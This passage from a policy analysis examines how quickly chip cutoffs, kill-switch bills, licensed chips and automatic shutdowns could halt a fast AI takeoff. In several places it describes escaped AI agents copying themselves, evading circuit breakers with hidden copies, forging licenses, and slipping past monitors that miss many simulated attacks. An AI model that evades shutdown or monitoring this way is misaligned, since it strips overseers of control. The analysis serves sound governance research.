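The totals assume a complete cutoff, but *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) describes how China is using chip-printing machines it can still buy to advance toward self-sufficiency in chips.

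A partial cutoff can achieve little even if it starts on time. In the earlier illustration, a project's effective compute grows 12-fold a year with new chips and 2.7-fold without them. On average, 42% of trade survives a complete ban. If the same share of the project's planned chip deliveries still arrived, its effective compute would grow about 6.5-fold a year.

### Can software sustain the growth alone?

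A chip cutoff could plausibly take effect in month five of the 18-month takeoff at the earliest. Even then, the takeoff could continue through better software alone.

Whether a timely chip cutoff delays the takeoff or prevents it depends on whether software research keeps accelerating afterward. Suppose new chips and better software each provide half of the project's growth in effective compute before the cutoff. Effective compute has grown 3.4-fold by month five, when the supply of new chips stops. If software research keeps accelerating as before, the remaining doublings take twice as long, and the takeoff ends in month 33 instead of month 19. If research effort stops growing, software improves by the same amount each month, and the rest of the thousandfold increase would take more than 170 years even if no chips ever failed.

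Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the case in which software can't sustain growth. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers improve the algorithms only by running experiments, which also need compute. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that

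growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute grows half as fast, time horizon also grows half as fast after a lag. If compute stops growing, progress keeps slowing. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, which show growth slowing from about 2028, AI in the model can do one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing large and small AI systems within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In both families, time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. They don't consider this decisive, because the data cover only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

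The test also doesn't settle the main question for a cutoff, which is whether AI researchers can find better algorithms without more compute. It shows only what more training compute does for a given set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume that finding better algorithms without more compute is impossible, but in an appendix they add research labor to the equation, and the time horizon can then keep growing through labor alone. AI could supply that labor, but AI researchers also run on chips, so Cunningham and colleagues list the compute for running them as a possible bottleneck, separate from the compute for experiments and training.

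*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that past data can't settle the dispute because software and computing power improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The paper also lists ways around a compute shortage: learning from small experiments, making experiments more efficient, choosing methods that need less compute, and finding improvements that need no experiments.

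### Does a decisive advantage need factories and robots?

If a project could gain a decisive advantage with software alone, for instance by hacking other countries' military systems, the response window would close during the software takeoff. If the project also needed factories and robots, the window would stay open while it built them, and it would depend on outside suppliers for longer.

Several estimates put the early pace of this buildout at about one doubling a year. *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with current technology their factories reproduce themselves about once a year. Later, very small machines that build things from tiny parts could be much faster.

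AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure using the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. These purchases show how much of its existing output an economy must use to produce more. It estimates that if machines did all the work, physical output would double roughly every year.

In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson calculated how much a single company would have to grow to overtake the rest of the world. A company that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines, would have to double it almost nine times to match the roughly $400 trillion held by everyone else. A country with a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share, would have to double only 1.6 times to match the rest of the world.

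| Doubling time | Company starting with $1 trillion | Country starting with a quarter of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.6 years | 19 months |
| 3 months | 26 months | 5 months |
| 1 month | 9 months | 7 weeks |

These times assume that the rest of the world doesn't grow. Against the company, even the longest chip response, 51 months, would come in time with yearly doubling, but only the shortest would with monthly doubling. Against the country, the sample response would be late even at the slowest rate in the table, unless the cutoff stopped the buildout itself.

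But a country could reach half of world output without dominating the world. Davidson argues that a country above that level could keep pulling ahead without trading with the others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected that a larger economy doesn't let a country coerce a nuclear-armed opponent. The American economy is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, and the United States still can't dictate to North Korea. Davidson replied that a large enough economic lead would probably give a country the technology to disable an opponent's nuclear forces. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that twice a rival's output could be equivalent to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.

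A leading country could also quietly end its dependence on foreign suppliers before they cut it off. Davidson thinks it would probably do this gradually, replacing the suppliers while still buying from them, so that its output never falls. Once it had finished, they could no longer withhold anything it needed. An early cutoff would force it to replace them all at once.

### Davidson and Kokotajlo on an embargo

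After Davidson published the essay in August 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start in AI of years, or possibly only months, and other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. He then doubted that an embargo would work, because this depends on how much manufacturing and raw material the country needs to start a robot economy.

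Davidson's main counterexample was ASML. If the first company to build superintelligence wanted better lithography machines, ASML could hold out for six months and make a deal with a rival that had caught up by then. The leader would have to offer ASML a large share of the profits, so it would be harder for the leader to outgrow everyone else.

Kokotajlo thought the leader would find a way around ASML. It could steal the company's data, buy the company, bribe its staff, or pay ASML's suppliers enough to build its own machines in under six months. He called ASML one of the closest things to a monopoly that an AI company would face, and thought sellers of robots and raw materials were too numerous to act together.

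Davidson answered that ASML already guards against theft by keeping knowledge offline and in its employees' heads. He also pointed out that ASML had built its factories from many years' worth of its suppliers' output, so a newcomer would lose many months even if it were far more efficient. Meanwhile, the rival could work with ASML and catch up partway. He conceded that ASML couldn't hold out if the leader could keep every rival from building comparable AI for years, for example by sabotage. Kokotajlo expected the leader to try to hold its rivals back.

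They also assumed different growth rates. Kokotajlo imagined progress at a hundred times the normal speed, so six months would bring 50 years of ordinary technological change. Davidson estimated that in such a takeoff, a rival six months behind would have about a millionth of the leader's effective compute. That gap implies about 20 doublings in six months, or one every nine days. Effective compute grows only 24-fold in the last six months of the 18-month takeoff, so the rival that ASML was waiting for would be much closer to the leader.

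Davidson first expected physical capital to double about once a year after human-level AI arrived, while a company would need monthly doublings to win. He later accepted that growth could be faster once AI had finished improving its own software. The most plausible route he saw for a company to win required a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and a doubling time that started at one month and kept shrinking, but he still thought it unlikely. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build molecular machines within three months at between 5% and 50%. In an interview summarized by Luisa Rodriguez, he also expects superintelligent AI to create a robot economy in months.

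A government embargo would be harder to evade than a refusal by ASML alone. If Germany and the United States joined the Netherlands, the leader couldn't buy optics from Zeiss or light sources from Cymer. It would have to steal or reinvent the technology, and Davidson's point about lost months would apply to each part. The suppliers also wouldn't need a rival to sell to, because they would be refusing for security reasons. But without a rival close behind, the leader might only need to outlast the suppliers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a gap of about four months between American and Chinese AI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though it suggests that the index understates it.

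### Can a threatened cutoff work before it binds?

A cutoff may influence a project long before any shortage, because its leaders can see the shortage coming. If they expect to need more chips next year, the threat of losing them could persuade them to accept inspections or postpone a dangerous training run today. In simplified form, they have reason to hold back if

chance that suppliers act × chance the project still needs them × cost of losing them > gain from going ahead

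Suppose losing the suppliers would harm the project four times as much as going ahead would help it. The leaders should then hold back if the chance that suppliers act, multiplied by the chance that the project still needs chips by then, exceeds 25%. If they put those chances at 60% and 90%, the product is 54%, and they should hold back. If they put the chance of needing chips at only 30%, the product is 18%, and they should go ahead.

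The first chance depends on the suppliers' reputation. When the United States halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and relented three months later, it gave buyers a reason to discount its next threat. Suppliers must also convince the project that they will keep selling if it complies. A project that expects to lose its chips anyway gains nothing by holding back, and may stockpile or rush, as Japan did in 1941.

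The second chance depends on how fast the project's leaders expect it to progress. Leaders who shared Davidson's doubts about replacing ASML would expect to need suppliers for years, while leaders who shared Kokotajlo's expectations might think they needed them for only a few more months. If the leaders overestimate how long they will need chips, a threat can work even when the cutoff itself would come too late. If they underestimate it, they may ignore the threat of a cutoff that would come in time.

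A coalition's threat is therefore stronger if it can act quickly. If suppliers could cut off its chips in five months, a project that expects an 18-month takeoff would still need chips for more than a year afterward. If the project expected the cutoff to take 27 months, it would plan to finish before the shortage began.

Competition also weakens the threat of a cutoff. In Gan's model of a pause, a race between two countries remains a stable outcome even when monitoring could deter cheating, because neither country gains by stopping alone. A project that expects its rivals to continue would likewise lose more by holding back.

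The argument also holds only if the target of the cutoff plans ahead and has something to lose. A company with investors and years of chip orders does. An AI agent that has escaped its operators may need only a few processors, in which case a chip shortage next year would give it no reason to stop. If it foresaw a power cut, it might copy itself elsewhere. For a project that can't move, the threat of a power cut remains effective until the end of the takeoff, because its chips need electricity every day. But the threat has to come from a government willing to stop its own country's project.

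## How much time could be saved by deciding in advance?

In the sample chip cutoff above, governments spend nine of the 27 months deciding to act and bringing in other suppliers. They could do much of this work before a crisis through pre-authorization, which means deciding in advance that a named body, or a machine, may act once a stated trigger occurs. A law can shorten the decision, an agreement between suppliers can shorten coordination, and changes to the chips or data centers can shorten the binding time.

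### Shutdown powers in Washington and California

Having legal authority ready can save weeks, as it did for the Federal Reserve in the 2008 financial crisis. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create such an authority for AI. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but wouldn't need their consent. One of these incidents must have occurred outside structured testing:

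- The AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also appeal to a federal court within 60 days. If the company refused to obey, the government might still have to sue, but the case could take less than the one to four weeks estimated above because the government would have a law written for the purpose.

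A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. OpenAI's expected computing bill for 2026 averages about $137 million a day, so a company that believed it was close to a breakthrough might pay the fine rather than comply.

The trigger also comes late, because the harm or misbehavior must already have happened. An AI that sped up research a hundredfold while obeying its developers would never set it off. The exception for testing could also cause disputes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the exception covered them. The bill applies only to companies that offer their AI to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A national project that sold nothing would therefore be exempt unless the department changed the definition.

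In September the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's request to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can prevent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill of the same name on September 24. But Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to pass anything before the November elections had essentially gone. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

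In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on September 18 to draft new AI safety rules. The order revived the kill switch from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The options first listed would have required companies to build an emergency shutoff (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*). Two months later, the recommendations went further and would let the state itself order an immediate shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

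| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | Trigger | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | A listed incident has occurred | In House committee in mid-September 2026 |
| California recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | Published November 18, 2026, not yet a bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" | Outline published November 19, 2026 |

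California's legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, but one passed by a two-thirds majority can take effect immediately. The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, so the state could act sooner.

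Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that until one of these proposals passes, the federal government has to rely on general laws, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. The EU's slow response to the 2026 agent incidents suggests that even a specific law wouldn't guarantee a quick decision.

### Sanctions that return unless somebody stops them

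When several governments have to agree before anything happens, one reluctant government can hold up all the others. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed this. The United Nations lifted its sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear program. Under a mechanism diplomats called the snapback, any country in the deal could notify the Security Council of a serious violation. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return. Each of the five permanent members could veto that resolution, so any one of them could bring the sanctions back over the objections of the others.

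France, Germany and Britain gave notice on August 28, 2025, to bring back UN sanctions on Iran. On September 19 the Security Council rejected a resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted, and a week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to wait another six months. The sanctions returned on September 27, 30 days after the notice. The Dutch controls on chipmaking machines, by comparison, took 11 months.

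The snapback made coordination faster, but it didn't speed up the decision to use it. The three countries acted more than six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019. The mechanism also couldn't force anyone to comply, and Russia and China declared the returned sanctions invalid. In August 2020, most of the Council had refused to recognize an American attempt to use the snapback because the United States had left the deal two years earlier.

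Chip-supplying countries could agree on a similar deadline. For example, licenses to export chips to a project might lapse 30 days after any member reported a violation, unless a majority voted to keep them. Each country would have to write the regulations beforehand, because writing them took up most of the Dutch delay. The agreement should also freeze deliveries during the 30 days so that the project couldn't stockpile chips.

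In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted a complete treaty so that leaders who decide to act don't have to write one first. It would start with the United States and China, which would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. Locating the chips could begin without the treaty, and would save time if leaders later changed their minds.

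### Chips that need permission to run

An ordinary chip embargo leaves a project's existing chips running. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 chips that work only with a valid license. If suppliers stopped renewing the licenses, the installed chips would stop working, so a foreign chip cutoff could take effect almost as fast as a power cut.

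How fast a cutoff takes effect depends on how often the chips need a new license. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a center for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that a chip could require a signal every minute. With a monthly license, a project that had just renewed could continue for another month.

The drawback of a short interval is that a fault in the licensing system can also stop the chips. The last column below assumes that the system fails for two days and that renewal dates are spread evenly.

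| Renewal interval (longest delay) | Growth if capability doubles every 4.3 months | Growth if it doubles every month | Chips stopped by a two-day fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | None | None | All |
| 1 day | Under 1% | 2% | All |
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 7% |
| 90 days | 1.6-fold | 8-fold | 2% |
| 1 year | 7-fold | About 4,000-fold | 0.5% |

Existing chips would be exempt from licensing until their owners replaced them. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip required a license, licensed chips would provide about 62% of the total after one year and 85% after two. But designers would first have to make the licenses hard to forge or bypass, and every country that makes advanced chips would have to require them, because a project that feared a cutoff would prefer to buy chips that didn't need a license.

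The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, takes a milder approach. It would have the Commerce Department require a way to check the location of advanced chips sold abroad. Sellers would have to report any chips that turned up in the wrong place.

One way to check is to send the chip a coded message from a server at a known location and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Weekly checks could expose a diverted shipment within days, whereas C4ADS published its findings eight months or more after the purchases.

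These checks would speed up detection only for smuggling, because they reveal where a chip is, not what it is computing. A chip found in the wrong country would still keep working until somebody switched it off.

### Data centers that a rival can disable

Plan A would build the cutoff into new data centers. The United States and China could each hold a switch that disables the other's new data centers. Alternatively, each country could build its own where the other could destroy them without starting a war. Plan A suggests that the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

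Disabling the new data centers is meant to undo the growth in computing power during the slowdown. If the agreement failed after several years, both countries might have 10 or 100 times as many chips as at the start. In Gan's model, 100 times as many chips would make research ten times as fast, and disabling the new data centers would remove that speedup.

A government that could cut the power to the project's newer data centers would not need a coalition, and the computers there would stop within minutes or hours. Older data centers would keep running, so the project would slow down rather than stop. A host country such as Canada or Mongolia would also gain influence, because it could cut the power to a foreign data center for its own reasons.

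Mistakes would do more harm if disabling a data center meant destroying it. After a false alarm, a government can turn a data center back on if it was only switched off, but it would have to rebuild a bombed one, and the other side might retaliate in the meantime. However, a switch is easier to hack, and a country that doubted its rival's switch would work might insist on a site it could bomb.

### Choosing which switch to use

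A government with the authority to stop an AI also has to know which action would stop it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which someone could intervene, each with narrow and broad options.

| Level | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Suspend one customer | End access for everyone |
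| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data center |

Narrow actions do less damage, but they work only if officials know exactly where the problem is. Suspending an account may be enough if a criminal is using a commercial model. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, companies that have never worked together may have to take several broad actions at once.

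Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the person able to carry out an order may not work for the AI's developer. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who can do that and how to reach them. They also need a way to confirm that it worked. They could prepare most of this in advance by keeping a list of contacts and holding drills, but they can find the source of an incident only once it has begun.

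A company can prepare in more detail because it controls its own systems. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automating the check for false alarms, rather than leaving it to staff, would save at most half an hour. That hardly matters in a response that takes months, but it could matter a great deal if a model is escaping, since copying a large model may take only minutes.

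An automatic shutdown can respond only to what its monitoring detects. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time, so an automatic shutdown that relied on it would never have responded to half of the attacks.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic circuit breakers mainly for accidents, such as groups of agents interacting too quickly for people to supervise. Disconnecting the agents from each other may end the problem. An AI that is deliberately evading control can adapt to a circuit breaker, and may leave hidden copies that restart when the restrictions end. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes a planned series of stronger measures for that case, which leaders authorize one at a time and keep in place until they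 have dealt with the threat. This is safer against such an AI, but each authorization takes time.

### The timetable without the decision and coordination delays

If pre-authorization removed both delays completely, the sample chip response would take

6 months to detect + 12 months to bind = 18 months

instead of 27. The table also shows a version with a 30-day clock and one in which the project's chips need a monthly license.

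| Preparation | Detection | Decision | Coordination | Binding | Total | Growth on the present trend | Growth in the 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 27 months | 78-fold | Over |
| 30-day clock | 6 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 19 months | 21-fold | Over |
| Immediate cutoff | 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 18 months | 18-fold | About 600-fold |
| Immediate cutoff with monthly licenses | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 months | 3-fold | 6-fold |

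Saving nine months moves the cutoff from eight months after the takeoff ends to just before it ends. By then the project has completed more than nine of its ten doublings, so the cutoff comes too late to prevent much. With a 30-day clock, the cutoff comes a few days after the takeoff ends.

Licensed chips save more time than the other two measures combined, because they cut the binding time from 12 months to one. They also stop the project's existing chips, not just its growth. But they are the least developed of the three measures, and they would have to be in most of the project's data centers before the takeoff began.

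After that, detection is the longest delay. In the fastest takeoff, taking six months to detect the project would be too long even if the chips stopped at once. The shortest detection time estimated above for a foreign government is three months. If outsiders noticed by then and the chips needed daily licenses, the chips would stop after about ninefold growth, with most of the thousandfold increase still to come.

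The zeros for decision time are optimistic, because someone usually has to certify that the trigger has occurred, and a government that doesn't want to act can always question the evidence. Iran's violations were public for six years before anyone successfully started the countdown to restoring sanctions.

### What false alarms would cost

A machine that can stop an AI without waiting for a person will sometimes stop it by mistake. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% a month and each month is independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

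1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

Over five years, the chance of a mistaken stop is about 45%. If ten projects each had such a system, the chance of at least one mistaken stop within a year would be about 70%.

Requiring two independent monitors to agree would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1% a year for each project. But it would also miss more real dangers. If each monitor catches 80% of them, both would catch the same danger only 64% of the time.

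The time lost to false alarms also depends on how long it takes to restart. If every false alarm took 18 days to reverse, as the June controls on Anthropic's models did, a project with a 1% chance of a false alarm each month would lose about two days a year on average. Stock exchanges limit the disruption by using short automatic pauses. When the S&P 500 index of American shares falls 7% in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. An AI shutdown could work the same way, with an automatic pause of a few hours that people could decide to extend. A short pause would be less useful against an AI that could behave well until the pause ended.

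### Damage to services that depend on AI

A shutdown could disrupt organizations around the world that use the model, and McEachran advises them to plan for one. Under the House bill, the Department of Homeland Security would have to consider letting them switch to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Switching to an earlier version would work well only if that version didn't have the same fault.

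Gruetzemacher argues that such preparations also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because they can expect manageable harm. The most severe measures in that framework include shutting down power grids, so the priorities are food, medicines and backup electricity. These preparations could shorten the decision delay without giving anyone new legal powers, and would also help in other disasters.

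### Who holds the switch

Whoever controls the switch could use it against a business competitor, a political opponent or a foreign country. The House bill would require the department to report every order to Congress, and would let companies appeal. But the report and any appeal would come after the shutdown, when a company may already have lost its customers.

Requiring, for example, three of five governments to agree before using the switch would prevent any one of them from misusing it alone, but it would bring back the coordination delay. A compromise would be to let any one government impose a pause of a few days, which would end unless the others voted to continue it. Unlike the snapback, this would still require their agreement for a long cutoff.

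The switch is also a target for hackers. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected kill switches and backdoors in chips, arguing that they would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. He compared them to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in means for officials to read messages. The US government promoted it in 1993, and a researcher found a flaw in it a year later.

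Someone who blocked license renewals could shut down thousands of data centers, and a capable AI that learned to forge licenses could keep its own chips running. Longer renewal intervals would give operators time to repair the system after an attack, but would also make a deliberate cutoff slower. Keeping the licensing computers offline and having people approve each batch by hand would involve the same tradeoff.

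### Dangers that no trigger describes

A trigger written in advance has to describe a danger no one has seen yet. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgment. Officials would have to decide under pressure what evidence was enough, and that decision is much of the delay that pre-authorization should remove. The House bill is more precise, but it mostly lists kinds of AI misbehavior, and a fast takeoff might involve none of them until the end.

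California's recommendations partly fill this gap. The state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. Officials could then set a trigger based on the pace of research instead of waiting for an incident.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of this kind, which Cotra believes the company has already crossed. Suppose the US government had made that threshold a trigger for stopping chip deliveries, and had stopped them in November 2026. If the shortage took 12 months to start slowing Anthropic's research, the slowdown would have begun a month before the earlier example's December 2027 takeoff. The government would also have cut off chips to one of the country's most valuable companies based on a very uncertain estimate.
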